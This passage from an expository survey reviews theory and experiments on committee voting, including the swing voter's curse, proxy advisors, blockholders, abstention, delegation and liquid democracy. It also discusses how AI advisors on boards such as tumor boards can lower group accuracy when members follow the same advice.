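An advisor can also do harm without reaching everyone. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2019) study groups in which each informed member can recommend an option to an audience of uninformed ones. Their theory implies that if some audiences are much larger than others, the uninformed members should not simply follow the advice they hear.

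Suppose three experts, each with an accuracy of 0.7, sit on a board with six members who know nothing. If each expert advises two of the six, every expert in effect controls three votes, and the board's accuracy is 0.784, the same as if the experts voted alone. If one expert instead advises four members and the others advise one each, the popular expert controls five of the nine votes, and accuracy drops to 0.70, even though the experts' evidence is no worse and their advice is still honest.

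A member of the large audience can work out that her vote is more likely to do harm than good. Without it, the popular expert controls four votes and the other two experts control four between them, so her vote matters only when both of the others disagree with the popular expert. In that case, the popular expert is wrong 70% of the time. This is the swing voter's curse again, although she has followed competent advice. If she abstains and a coin toss settles ties, accuracy rises to 0.742. If a second follower of the popular expert also abstains, it returns to 0.784.

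An AI assistant that half a board consults is in the same position as the popular expert. Each user may be right to think it more reliable than a junior colleague, but none can see from their own conversation how many others have asked it the same question. The provider, or the hospital that bought the system, could count how many did. Limiting how many members of one board receive the same recommendation may sometimes improve decisions more than making the recommendation slightly more accurate.

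### Advice that discourages people from finding out for themselves

The models so far assume that private evidence takes no effort to obtain. In practice somebody has to read the file, and advice can make that seem unnecessary. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies this problem among shareholders. Proxy advisors are companies that sell voting recommendations to investment funds for use at shareholder meetings. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services, had more than 1,600 institutional clients at the time and covered almost 40,000 meetings around the world.

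In the model, all shareholders want the proposal to pass only if it raises the firm's value. Each can pay for their own research, buy the advisor's recommendation, or do neither and vote at random. Research with accuracy $p$ is worth $(p - \tfrac12)$ times the probability that the shareholder's vote is pivotal, so shareholders do less research when their votes are less likely to change the outcome.

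Malenko and Malenko work through an example with 35 shareholders, where research is right with probability 0.65 and costs each shareholder 1.5% of what they have at stake. Without an advisor, each shareholder does research with probability 0.445, and the majority is right about 79% of the time, compared with 97% if everybody did research. When an advisor sells recommendations at the price that earns it the most, the group becomes more accurate only if the advisor's accuracy is above about 0.92. If the advisor's accuracy is between 0.64 and 0.92, nobody does research and the group is less accurate than it would be without an advisor. By the model's formulas, an advisor with an accuracy of 0.7 lowers the group's accuracy to about 67%, because roughly a quarter of the shareholders buy the advice and the rest vote at random.

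When nobody else does research, a tied vote gives no information about whether the advice is right, so even a careful shareholder compares only the accuracy and price of the two sources. That comparison leaves out the benefit everyone else gets from a vote whose mistakes are independent of the advisor's.

Part of the damage comes from pricing, because the advisor earns more by selling to a few shareholders at a high fee. Even a perfect advisor would therefore raise the group's accuracy only to about 84%. If research costs half as much, more shareholders do their own when there is no advisor, so even a perfect advisor makes the group less accurate.

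AI advice is often nearly free, which removes the pricing problem but can make the other problem worse. Malenko and Malenko ask what fee would be best for the firm. If the advisor is less accurate than the group would be without it, the fee should be high enough that no one buys the advice. If the advisor is more accurate, the fee should be close to zero, and everyone should follow the advice. This is the silence test, except that the advisor's accuracy must exceed 79% instead of 97%. A group should compare advice with what its members would actually find out on their own. If they would do no research anyway, informative advice can only help.

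### Large holders who leave votes uncast

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2017), in *Blockholder Voting*, examine a voter who has too much weight by right. A blockholder is a shareholder with a large stake, often defined as 5% or more, and therefore with many votes. In their model she has better information than each small shareholder and wants the same outcome. The number of votes she should cast depends on how her evidence compares with theirs:

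$$\frac{\log\bigl(q/(1-q)\bigr)}{\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)},$$

rounded down to an even number, since the model lets her vote only in pairs to avoid ties. The rule follows from the optimal weights of Nitzan and Paroush, and the number of small shareholders does not enter into it.

Suppose she has six votes and an accuracy of 0.8, and seven other shareholders each have one vote and an accuracy of 0.65. The ratio is 2.24, so she should cast two votes and withhold four. The group's accuracy is then 0.862, compared with 0.800 if she casts none and 0.809 if she casts all six, in which case only a unanimous opposition can outvote her. The same would be true of a single AI system that voted on behalf of six absent board members.

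American rules require investment funds to vote in their clients' best interests, and funds often interpret this as a duty to vote every share. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue that such a duty wastes other shareholders' information. They also note that a blockholder who has to cast every vote has more to lose from being ignorant, and may do more research. In their model, that incentive disappears if she can sell the shares she would rather not vote.

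The opposite problem arises when a blockholder has good information but too few votes. If she keeps her view to herself, the best the others can do is either all vote or all abstain. If she announces it first, just enough of them should copy her to give her view the right number of votes, while the rest vote on their own evidence. An advisor is the extreme case, a blockholder with no votes. Because everyone hears the announcement, it is hard to decide who should copy it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro suggest that where shareholders differ in accuracy, the least accurate are the natural candidates.

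### Alternatives to silence

An advisor, or the people who deploy it, can often do better than staying silent. The table compares several arrangements for seven voters, each with an accuracy of 0.65, and advisors at three levels of accuracy.

| Arrangement | Advisor at 0.7 | Advisor at 0.8 | Advisor at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor is silent | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| All hear the advice and obey | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
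| All hear it and vote as in the mixed equilibrium | 0.803 | 0.828 | 0.900 |
| Only some hear it, and they obey | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.904 |
| All vote on their own evidence, with a lower bar for the advised option | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.915 |

**Advising only some members.** In the fourth row, the advisor privately advises one voter if its accuracy is 0.7, two if it is 0.8 and three if it is 0.9. Those voters have good reason to follow the advice, and the others have good reason to vote on their own evidence, so the arrangement does not depend on anyone's restraint. It does better than silence in all three columns. Kawamura and Vlaseros mention a similar equilibrium, in which everyone hears the advice but only certain members follow it, and set it aside because real people would struggle to agree on who does what. An advisor that chooses its audience removes that difficulty, but colleagues may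 object that some of them have information the rest were not allowed to see.

**Advising after voters have recorded a view.** If each doctor writes down an opinion, hears the AI and then votes, the theory predicts no improvement, because every doctor still has the same two signals when voting. Having doctors vote one after another does not reliably help either. *Sequential Voting Procedures* identifies several cases in which this leads to the same outcomes as voting all at once.

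Recording opinions does help if the board sees the count before its final vote. Seven doctors who know that they split five to two against the AI can tell that they should overrule it, and that they should follow it if they split only four to three against it. With an AI whose accuracy is 0.7, they would reach the accuracy of 0.821 in the table's last row. The Mainz tumor board, which settled on a decision before it saw the models' advice, had this information in a less exact form. Any further benefit from recording opinions first would have to come from psychological effects that the model leaves out, such as people sticking to what they have written down.

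**Giving evidence without a verdict.** In the public-signal model, giving doctors evidence that points to treatment A has the same effect as recommending A. Withholding the verdict could help if the evidence is rich enough for the doctors to interpret it independently, because they would then make some different mistakes, which could cancel out. An AI leaves more room for independent interpretation if it points out an unexplained shadow on a scan than if it names the operation.

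Commercial incentives may also make an advisor's evidence more reliable than its recommendations. In *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice*, Malenko, Malenko and Spatt analyze an advisor whose recommendations reach all shareholders but whose research reports go only to subscribers. The advisor profits from tilting its recommendations against the option that initially seemed likelier, because a contested vote makes information more valuable, but its reports should be precise and unbiased.

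Evidence from a partisan source is more dangerous. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2017) considers an expert who always wants the same option and cannot lie, but decides in advance how precisely to describe the facts. The expert's statements never make a single voter's decision worse, but they always worsen the decision of a group of seven or more, even though the voters know about the bias and use their best equilibrium. A true statement can still lead everyone to vote the same way, so that their independent evidence is lost, and a larger group has more of it to lose.

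Disclosing how reliable the advice is can also do harm. Malenko and Malenko consider an advisor that is right 70% of the time on half of all proposals and 50% of the time on the rest. Shareholders who don't know which proposals are which treat the advice as 60% accurate, and the group does about as well as with no advisor. If they are told, they ignore the worthless advice but stop doing research on the other proposals, and the group becomes less accurate overall. This result depends on research being costly, and doctors who have already examined the patient would have less research left to skip.

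**Changing the voting procedure.** According to *Voting with public information* (Liu, 2019), following the expert is almost always an equilibrium under the usual rules for simultaneous voting, while voting on one's own signal no longer is. As a remedy, the paper's 2015 version proposes a voting threshold that depends on the public signal's content and accuracy. When members share a goal, this threshold makes voting on one's own signal an equilibrium again, and the vote uses all the available information.

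On the board of seven with an AI that is right with probability 0.7, the option the AI recommends should need only three votes, and the other option should need five. A doctor's vote is pivotal when the other six split four to two against the AI. If her own evidence also points against the AI, the private signals are five to two against it, which is enough to overrule it. If her evidence supports the AI, the signals are four to three against it, which is not enough. In both cases she should vote according to her own evidence, because the threshold already accounts for the AI's recommendation.

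This rule gives the best result in every column of the table, but it requires good estimates of both accuracies. It also has the same effect as giving the AI two votes, or four if its accuracy is 0.9. A hospital that lets an AI advise its doctors but not vote would have to decide whether to accept this effect.

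## Experiments and election data: do people abstain when they know less?

To avoid the swing voter's curse, a voter may have to leave the ballot blank despite having a favorite. Researchers have tested whether people do this by putting volunteers into small groups, giving them evidence about which of two options is correct, and paying every member when the group decides correctly. The payment gives everyone the same goal, as in a common-interest vote.

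### Groups of seven with computer partisans

Battaglini and colleagues ran the first laboratory test of the curse, using the groups of seven described earlier, in which each person has a one-in-four chance of knowing the correct option. In some sessions a computer added two or four partisan votes, always for the same option. When both options were equally likely to be correct, the uninformed abstained at these rates:

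| Partisans | Predicted abstention | Observed abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% |

In every condition, the uninformed voted only slightly more often than the theory predicts. Without partisans, the group would be right 93% of the time if all the uninformed abstained. If they instead guessed at random in 9% of cases, the group would be right about 90% of the time, still far better than the 76% it would reach if everyone voted.

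The sessions with partisans are stronger evidence that people were thinking about the other votes. The uninformed voted 9% of the time when there were no partisans and 81% of the time when there were four. They knew nothing in either case, so low confidence doesn't explain the increase, but a wish to cancel the partisans' votes does.

Uneven odds caused more mistakes. When one option was correct with probability 5/9 and there were no partisans, the uninformed should still all have abstained, but they voted for the likelier option 20% of the time. Such a vote lowers the group's accuracy by about seven percentage points if the other uninformed members abstain, but it is tempting because it is more likely to be right than wrong.

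A follow-up, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), repeated the experiment with groups three times as large. Uninformed members again abstained when there were no partisans and voted against partisans when there were, more often as the partisan imbalance grew. Groups without partisans made good use of their information, but as the imbalance increased, accuracy fell significantly more than the theory predicts. In most conditions, people in the larger groups also voted slightly more often for the partisans' option, which an uninformed member has no good reason to do. Coordinating opposing votes without talking is harder than abstaining, and each stray vote for the partisans' option must also be cancelled.

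### Leaving it to the expert

Informed members of those groups were never wrong. Morton and Tyran studied the more realistic case in which even the best-informed member can be mistaken. They put 141 people in Copenhagen into committees of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, the committee had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Everyone knew how accurate each member's signal was, and the better signals went to different people from round to round.

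| Members' accuracies | Group accuracy if all vote | If only the better-informed vote | Abstention by the less-informed | Observed group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.87 |
| 0.83, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 0.83, 0.83, 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 32% | 0.86 |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.72 | – | 7% | 0.69 |
| 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.89 | – | 6% | 0.83 |

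(In the last two rows, where nobody is better informed, the abstention rate is for all members.)

Morton and Tyran designed the first two committees so that the two weaker members should leave the decision to the expert on the first but vote on the second. Doing so raises accuracy from 0.83 to 0.90 on the first committee and by the same amount on the second. Both patterns are equilibria on each committee, as on the two boards of three described earlier, so the members have to settle on the better one without discussing it.

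On the first committee, the weaker members nearly always abstained. On the second, all three members voted according to their signals in only 41% of decisions, and in 30% the two weaker members left the choice to an expert whose signal was barely more accurate than theirs. In another 22%, one weaker member voted and the other abstained. This arrangement has the lowest expected accuracy, 0.81, because the two remaining votes often tie. Of the 72 people who served on both kinds of committee, half responded correctly to having the weaker signal, mostly abstaining on the first and mostly voting on the second. Almost all the others mostly abstained on both.

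Behavior in the third committee is harder to reconcile with the theory. If both experts vote, the weaker member should vote too. Her vote matters only when they disagree, and her evidence is right 79% of the time, whereas without her vote a coin toss would decide. Yet people in her position abstained 32% of the time, usually while both experts voted. Morton and Tyran conclude that many people follow a norm of letting the experts decide. This norm agrees with the theory on the first committee but makes the group less accurate on the other two.

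People with equally good evidence abstained far more often when a colleague was better informed. Those whose signals were right 65% of the time abstained in 92% of cases when a colleague's signal was right 90% of the time, but in 7% of cases on committees of equals, where everyone's signal was right 65% of the time. Previous experience also mattered. On the first committee, weaker members abstained 97% of the time if they had come from the second committee, but 83% of the time if they had come from a committee of equals, where almost everyone votes.

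### Why people vote when they should abstain

In other experiments people abstained too little. Mengel and Rivas (2017), in *Common value elections with private information and informative priors*, formed groups of four and gave each person a private signal with an accuracy anywhere between 0.5 and 1. When the two options were equally likely at the start, members with an accuracy below 0.67 should have abstained, which is about 34% of them. About 28% did. With weaker signals, between 0.5 and 0.75, only 10% to 17% abstained. (Mengel and Rivas give the prediction for this case as 16%, but the cutoff of 0.58 that they calculate implies about 32%.)

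The results were different when everyone knew in advance that blue was correct with probability 0.95. A member whose own signal pointed to red then had conflicting evidence. In theory, she should vote red if her signal's accuracy is above 0.86, vote blue if it is below 0.54, and abstain in between. About 64% of the people in this position should have abstained, but roughly 30% did. More than half voted blue, when only about a tenth should have. They voted blue about as often when their signal was nearly certain as when it was worthless.

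As a result, better private evidence did not improve these groups' decisions. With even odds, groups whose signals ranged up to 1 were right about 12 percentage points more often than groups whose signals stopped at 0.75. With the strong prior, both kinds of group were right a little over 90% of the time, although always voting blue would be expected to be right 95% of the time. In the last five rounds, the groups with the better signals were about 15 percentage points less accurate than the others.

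Some people may dislike abstaining. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro held paper-ballot elections in which some voters had useful evidence and others had none. Voting carried a small fee, so uninformed people who abstained both helped the group and saved money. Still, 55% of the uninformed voted for one of the two candidates. When the ballot also offered an explicit "no vote" option, this share fell to 33%. The share who abstained stayed about the same, and 21% chose the new option.

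Under compulsory voting with an ordinary ballot, 14% of the uninformed voters (five people) spoiled their ballots. Four handed in a blank and one added a "no vote" option. When the ballot included a "no vote" option, 39% chose it and nobody spoiled a ballot. The samples are small, and the drop from 55% to 33% under voluntary voting was statistically significant by one test but not by another.

Ambrus and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people differ in what they consider their duty. They estimate that 45% are averse to doing anything other than voting for a candidate, and that only 14% have no such scruples. The rest accept an official "no vote" but object to spoiling a ballot, and some of them also object to staying away. The researchers also note that some people who guess may just enjoy having an even chance of backing the winner. On either explanation, the number of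 uninformed votes depends partly on how the ballot is laid out.

### Abstaining compared with delegating

A member who knows little can also delegate. In liquid democracy, voters may delegate their votes freely and can choose a different person for each question. Supporters expect this to combine the advantages of referendums and expertise. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2024) tested it against abstention and ordinary majority voting in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*.

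The first experiment had groups of five with one expert and groups of fifteen with three. The experts' signals were right with probability 0.70. The other members had accuracies spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.70, and each knew only their own. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or delegate their vote to a randomly chosen expert. In others, they could vote or abstain. The table gives the accuracy the model predicts. Mooers and colleagues calculated all the figures except the one for fifteen voters in the last row, which follows from their rules.

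| What non-experts do | Five voters, one expert | Fifteen voters, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| All vote | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Abstain if below 0.58 | 0.724 | 0.849 |
| Delegate if below the best cutoff | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| All abstain | 0.700 | 0.784 |
| All delegate | 0.700 | 0.767 |

The best cutoff for delegating is an accuracy of 0.543 in the smaller group and 0.532 in the larger one, so someone with an accuracy of 0.55 should keep her vote even though the experts reach 0.70. The cutoff is lower than the one for abstaining because delegating removes one independent opinion, as abstaining would, and also counts an expert's opinion again, including any mistake in it. In the group of fifteen, only about 16% of non-experts should delegate, while 40% should abstain if that is the option offered instead.

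The last row shows that delegation can go wrong even when all the recipients are equally good. If twelve non-experts hand their votes to three experts at random, about a fifth of the time one expert gets a majority of all the votes and decides alone. If the twelve abstain instead, each expert has one vote. The popular expert with the large audience creates the same problem, but here it arises by chance.

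The 150 participants abstained about as often as the theory predicts, but delegated two to three times as often as it predicts. In the groups of fifteen, the average participant delegated when their accuracy was below about 0.61, instead of 0.53. According to Mooers and colleagues, that mistake alone should reduce the group's accuracy by slightly under 3% compared with everyone voting, and the measured loss was 2.7%. Groups of five lost more, partly through bad luck, because their experts' signals were right only 67% of the time.

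Groups that could abstain did about as well as groups in which everyone voted. They missed most of the gain in the table because about one vote in ten went against the voter's signal, usually when the signal was weak. Since these rules usually lead to the same decision, Mooers and colleagues used the data to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment and looked at the cases where the decisions differed. With fifteen voters, full participation beat delegation in 67% of the repetitions and abstention in 26%. With five voters, the figures were 85% and 48%.

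The second experiment gave no probabilities, because seeing 0.55 and 0.70 side by side might itself push people to delegate. Participants recruited online saw 300 moving dots for one second. Most dots moved at random, but 3% or 5% drifted left or right, and participants had to say which direction. They then chose whether to vote on the group's answer or delegate or, in other sessions, whether to vote or abstain. The experts were the 20% of the group who had done best over the previous 40 tasks.

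The replication is valuable because its task was very different from the first. Delegation was again more than twice as common as abstention in groups of five, and 60% more common in groups of fifteen. Full participation was the most accurate rule at every group size, including 125, with abstention close behind and delegation last. About 9% of the people who did the easier version were right less than half the time across all 120 tasks, a possibility that most voting models exclude.

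Participants in this experiment estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy. On the easier version, they put their own accuracy at 58% on average, when it was 59%, and the experts' at 71%, when it was 63%. People who have just scored in the top fifth were partly lucky, so their next scores tend to be closer to the average. Under the logarithmic rule of Nitzan and Paroush, an expert with 63% accuracy deserves about 1.6 times the weight of a non-expert with 58% accuracy, while an expert with 71% accuracy would deserve about 2.8 times the non-expert's weight. Two non-experts who agree should therefore overrule an expert, but they would be right to defer if the expert were as accurate as participants believed.

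People overrated the experts, but that does not fully explain why they preferred to delegate, because the preference remained when Mooers and colleagues took people's beliefs into account. Another explanation they consider is that abstaining might seem cowardly. People would then abstain too little, but in the first experiment they abstained about the right amount and delegated too much. They also consider whether people distrust the other non-experts and want to strengthen the experts against them. But participants learned after each round how many others had delegated, and they did not adjust to it.

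The paper's favored explanation is that people who may delegate compare themselves with one expert and forget that others are delegating too. Delegating would always be right if only they and the expert were involved. By contrast, deciding whether to abstain draws attention to everyone who will still be voting. In support of this explanation, how often people delegated did not depend on group size.

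Delegation can still help in principle. Mooers and colleagues prove that if some members may have evidence barely better than a coin toss, a group can always do better with a little delegation than with none. But if a single expert's accuracy is 0.75 and everyone else's is at least 0.65, everyone should vote, however many others there are.

### Evidence from real elections

Voters in real elections often leave part of the ballot blank, as nearly a million people in Illinois did in 1994. In the American surveys that McMurray (2010) used in *Empirical Evidence of Strategic Voter Abstention*, about a quarter of those who had voted for president did not vote in a race for governor or senator on the same ballot. In earlier research he reviews, political knowledge best predicted whether people completed the ballot, and education best predicted whether they voted at all.

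The causation behind such correlations could run the other way, because people who intend to vote have more reason to inform themselves. David Lassen's 2005 study of Copenhagen avoids this problem. The city had tried decentralized administration in four of its fifteen districts before holding a referendum on extending it to the rest. Residents of those four districts therefore knew more about the proposal for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics. Lassen found that being informed made people more likely to vote.

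This shows that information can raise turnout, but not why. An uninformed citizen may stay at home to leave the decision to people who know more, or because she can't tell which side she prefers and so doesn't think voting is worth the trip. Both explanations predict that people who learn more will vote more. A voter who leaves a race blank on her ballot has already made the trip, so the trip can't be her reason for skipping that race. But she might still have skipped it for reasons that don't require her to think about what other voters know, such as finding guessing unpleasant, losing interest by the bottom of the page, or thinking it improper to make a choice she can't justify.

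McMurray looked for a prediction on which the explanations differ. If people abstain to defer to others, whether they vote should depend on how much they know compared with their fellow voters. For example, someone with a high school education should be more likely to vote in a state where few people went to college than in one where most did. If people abstain because they lack confidence in their own choice, only their own knowledge should matter.

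To test this, he used interviews from the American National Election Studies, a survey conducted before and after each presidential election. He measured how informed people were in four rough ways: education, age, income, and the interviewer's impression of how much they knew about politics. He ranked each person on these measures among respondents from the same state and year. People with a higher rank were more likely to vote, even among those with the same level of education or knowledge. Once he took rank into account, the level itself made no significant difference. The pattern held for presidential elections, for primaries, and for state races among people who had already voted for president.

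The theory of strategic abstention predicts this, but differences in confidence could also explain it. Someone surrounded by better-informed neighbors may feel less competent than an equally knowledgeable person elsewhere and skip a race for that reason, without considering when her vote would be decisive. Campaigns may also put more effort into contacting the best-educated people in each state, and people they contact are more likely to vote. The measurements are also rough, since a ranking could rest on as few as 15 respondents and non-voters in these surveys often claim to have voted.

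Morton and Tyran's committee experiment avoids most of these difficulties, because the experimenters changed the colleagues' information while leaving a member's own evidence the same. But a simple habit of deferring to experts would produce most of what they observed. The response to partisans is the best evidence that at least some people reason about the other votes, and no survey has measured it as cleanly. Real voters also disagree about more than facts, and a citizen has little reason to defer to a well-informed neighbor who wants a different outcome.

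### What an AI member could gain by abstaining

An AI member could apply a cutoff without feeling a civic duty to vote, and without casting the stray votes against its own evidence that erased most of the gain in Mooers and colleagues' groups. The predicted accuracies are therefore a better guide to how it would perform than the participants' behavior. In the group of fifteen, the best use of abstention raises accuracy by 1.7 percentage points compared with everyone voting. If all twelve non-experts abstain, accuracy falls by 4.8 points. Delegation could raise accuracy by 1.1 points or lower it by about 6.5.

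The gain also disappears if the cutoff is slightly wrong. If the non-experts in the group of fifteen abstain below an accuracy of 0.65 instead of 0.58, the model gives a group accuracy of about 0.828, which is a little worse than if everyone had voted. An AI would need to estimate its accuracy on the case to within a few percentage points to be sure that abstaining helps. Better experts do not change the gain much. When Mooers and colleagues raised the experts' accuracy to 0.9 and let the non-experts' accuracy range up to the same level, the best use of delegation improved accuracy by 3.5% in the group of five and by 0.8% in the group of fifteen.

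Abstention helps much more when some members know far more than others. It raised the predicted accuracy of the groups of seven from 76% to 93%, because most members knew nothing and the rest knew the answer. On the first Copenhagen committee, where the expert was far ahead of the other two, it added seven points. An AI member of a tumor board would be in a similar position to the less informed members if its file lacked a biopsy result that the pathologist had seen. If it has roughly the same evidence as the doctors and is only somewhat less reliable, it should usually vote, provided its mistakes are not the same as theirs.

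How the board collects votes matters for an AI, as it did for the people in Ambrus and colleagues' elections. An AI that must answer "treatment A" or "treatment B" will guess when it has no evidence, and its guess will count like any other vote.

The larger risk may come from the doctors themselves abstaining or delegating their votes. People in these experiments delegated too many votes to anyone labeled an expert, and they overestimated experts chosen for recent good results. A hospital would risk both mistakes if it picked the AI system that had done best on its last forty cases and then let doctors delegate their votes to it.

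## Experiments: what groups do with advice

An expert can gain control of a board's decision without any member deliberately handing over a vote, if the whole board hears the expert's recommendation and enough members follow it. In theory, members may obediently follow the recommendation, or they may reach the mixed equilibrium, in which nearly everyone keeps voting on private evidence and the advice helps a little. Kawamura and Vlaseros ran an experiment to see which happens.

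### Committees with a public signal

At the University of Edinburgh, volunteers in committees of seven or fifteen voted on whether a prize was in a blue box or a yellow one. Each member privately saw a color that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, everyone also saw a shared color that was right 70% of the time. Nobody could abstain or talk. The committees stayed together for sixty rounds, and after each round the members learned which box held the prize and how the votes had split. The instructions called the shared color "public information" and stated its accuracy, but never mentioned an expert.

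Kawamura and Vlaseros chose these numbers so that groups would be less accurate if they followed the advice, since with private signals alone a group of seven should be right 80% of the time and a group of fifteen 89%.

| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for own signal when it conflicted with the advice | 35% | 31% |
| The same in the mixed equilibrium | 94% | 97% |
| Decisions that matched the advice | 98% | 100% |
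| The same in the mixed equilibrium | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy with advice | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy without advice | 70.0% | 82.8% |

The committees of fifteen lost almost 13 percentage points of accuracy by hearing advice that was more reliable than any member's own signal. The advice was wrong in 108 of their 360 decisions, and they followed it every time. This is to be expected, because members followed their own signal in only 31% of the cases where it conflicted with the advice, and at that rate a committee of fifteen would outvote wrong advice less than 1% of the time. Members barely improved with practice. In the committees of fifteen, the share who followed their own signal in a conflict rose from 28% in the first twenty rounds to 33% in the last twenty, and in the committees of seven it did not rise.

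The averages combine members who voted very differently. In the committees of fifteen, 23 of the 90 members always voted with the public signal, and four always voted with their private signal.

For committees of seven, the difference between 73.9% and 70.0% is not statistically significant. The advice did no measurable harm because the committees without it did badly. Their members voted against their only piece of evidence about 15% of the time, which lowers the accuracy of a single vote from 0.65 to about 0.60 and that of the majority from 0.80 to about 0.72. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.7 should have kept quiet according to the jury formula, but it made little difference to these committees whether the advisor spoke.

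### Why the members went along

Obedient voting is an equilibrium, so following the advice is a sensible response when everyone else follows it. Kawamura and Vlaseros found from the observed voting rates that enough members dissented for a close vote to count as evidence against the advice. In committees of both sizes, a member whose signal conflicted with the advice would therefore have done better to vote for her own signal.

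Perhaps the advice was hard to ignore because it appeared on the screen in every round. In another version, with three committees of fifteen, the experimenters explained once, at the start, that the computer put the prize in the blue box 70% of the time. After that, the screen showed only the private signal. The information was mathematically the same, but people now followed their own signal in 60% of the cases where the two conflicted, about twice as often as before. Even so, 92% of the committees' decisions went with the blue box. If all members voted at the average rates, such a committee would be right about 76% of the time, recovering about half of the accuracy lost because of the advice.

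To test whether people used the public signal just to coordinate, whatever its quality, the experimenters lowered its accuracy to 60%, slightly below that of the private signals. Members then followed their own signal in 82% of conflicts, and across all rounds they voted with it about as often as people who had no public signal. They evidently compared the two percentages and followed the higher one. That is the right way to decide alone, but a committee of fifteen whose members will all follow the public signal is better off with it only if its accuracy exceeds 89%, which they could reach together by voting on their private signals.

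Few people recognized this when a questionnaire tested them. After the last round, 135 members of committees of fifteen could earn money by choosing whether a computer should cast all fifteen votes according to everyone's private signals or according to the public signal alone. They chose once for a public signal that is right 60% of the time and once for one that is right 70% of the time. Following the private signals is better in both cases. Only 45 people, a third, got both answers right. About 85% preferred the private signals to the 60% public signal, but only 39% preferred them to the 70% one. One would expect this pattern from people who think that fifteen opinions, each right 65% of the time, are together right about 65% of the time.

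Understanding the point helped, but not enough. Among members who had seen the advice on the screen, those who answered both questions correctly followed their own signal in 46% of conflicts, compared with 21% for the rest. Of everyone who answered correctly, only 29% expected a majority of their committee to prefer the private signals to a public signal of 70%. A member who expects the majority to follow the public signal has little reason to dissent, because her vote will not change the outcome. For the same reason, teaching the arithmetic to one or two doctors on a board would probably achieve little. The whole board would have to learn it, and each doctor would have to know that the others had.

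### Sending different advice to different people

Advice can also do harm when it reaches only part of a group. Buechel and Mechtenberg tested their theory of popular experts and found that communication before a vote can indeed make the group's decision worse.

An advisor who can choose the audience might be able to use this. In theory, telling only a few members works better than telling no one, but only if people follow a recommendation that serves the group and reveals only part of what the advisor knows. *For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) tested recommendations of this kind online with 2,600 people in groups of four. The task was to allocate places in two options, each with room for two people, without a vote. Each person knew their own payoff from one option but only the possible payoffs from the other. A computer with access to all the payoffs gave each person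 a private recommendation chosen to maximize the group's total, and the participants knew that this was its aim.

When nobody has a strong initial preference, everyone should follow such a recommendation, and the group should reach the highest possible total. In the experiment, about 71.5% of people followed it. Even where individual and group interests agreed, the groups did no better than groups whose members simply learned their own payoffs. When the recommendation went against their own interest, 38.0% of people still followed it. Dasgupta and colleagues found that this was largely because they misunderstood the game. They also cite an experiment by Ziegler in which people followed private, tailored signals less often than a public one, partly because they disliked the complexity and the unequal treatment.

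Ignoring some of the advice does less harm on a voting board than in this allocation game. When an AI with an accuracy of 0.8 privately advises two of seven doctors, the board is right 84.2% of the time if both follow the advice, compared with 80.0% without any advice. If each doctor instead follows the advice with probability 0.715 and otherwise votes on their own evidence, the board is still right 83.6% of the time. Resentment of selective advice is therefore a bigger obstacle to the plan than doctors sometimes disregarding it.

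### When agreement is a warning

In the Edinburgh experiment, each extra signal pointing to blue made blue more likely. This isn't always true when the signals have a common cause. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and three honest reviewers each independently judge it correctly with probability 0.7. If the product is bad, half the time the seller replaces their reviews with three good ones he has bought. A product with two good reviews and one bad one is then good with probability 0.82, but a product with three good reviews is good with probability only 0.40, because the seller probably bought them.

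In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) studied how people cope with evidence like this, both alone and in groups. Groups of three chose between red and blue over six rounds, and everyone earned money if the choice was correct. Performance was poor, and groups were about as accurate as individuals. People who failed to see that agreement could be suspicious would all have erred on the same cases, so voting could not cancel their mistakes. The complicated evidence did make people in heterogeneous groups more honest with one another than they were when the signals were independent, as game theory had predicted.

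If a board consults three AI systems trained on much the same data, three matching recommendations may justify little more confidence than one. Nothing in Fehrler and colleagues' results suggests that a larger board would correct for this.

### Committees that talk before voting

The members of the Edinburgh committees could not tell each other what they had seen. Goeree and Yariv (2011) found in an experiment that committees often do better than theory predicts when their members can communicate. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) set out to explain this result through an experiment with 186 people in Berlin. In committees of three, each member saw a private signal that was correct 60% of the time, sent the others a message reading "red" or "blue", and then voted. Everyone earned money if the committee chose correctly. Each member also earned a smaller bonus for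 voting red, whatever the outcome, which tempted them to vote red and leave the correct decision to the others.

| Voting rule and bonus | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, small bonus | 62% | 68% |
| Majority, large bonus | 50% | 67% |
| Unanimity, small bonus | 64% | 78% |
| Unanimity, large bonus | 64% | 73% |

The figures measure how often a committee chose the option that most of its private signals favored. In every version, committees did so more often than even the most optimistic equilibrium predicted. Between 79% and 96% of messages were truthful, depending on the version and the color, and members mostly voted with the majority of messages. Breitmoser and Valasek attribute this to overreaction, a tendency to treat the latest piece of evidence as more reliable than it is. People who overrate their evidence also overrate how much their own honest message and vote will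 matter, so the bonus tempts them less.

Doing better than the prediction is a modest achievement here, because the bonus made the prediction so low. The majority of three such signals is right only 65% of the time. Committees that voted by majority went against what most of their signals indicated in about a third of their games, so one would expect them to be right less than 59% of the time. A single member who always followed her own signal would be right 60% of the time.

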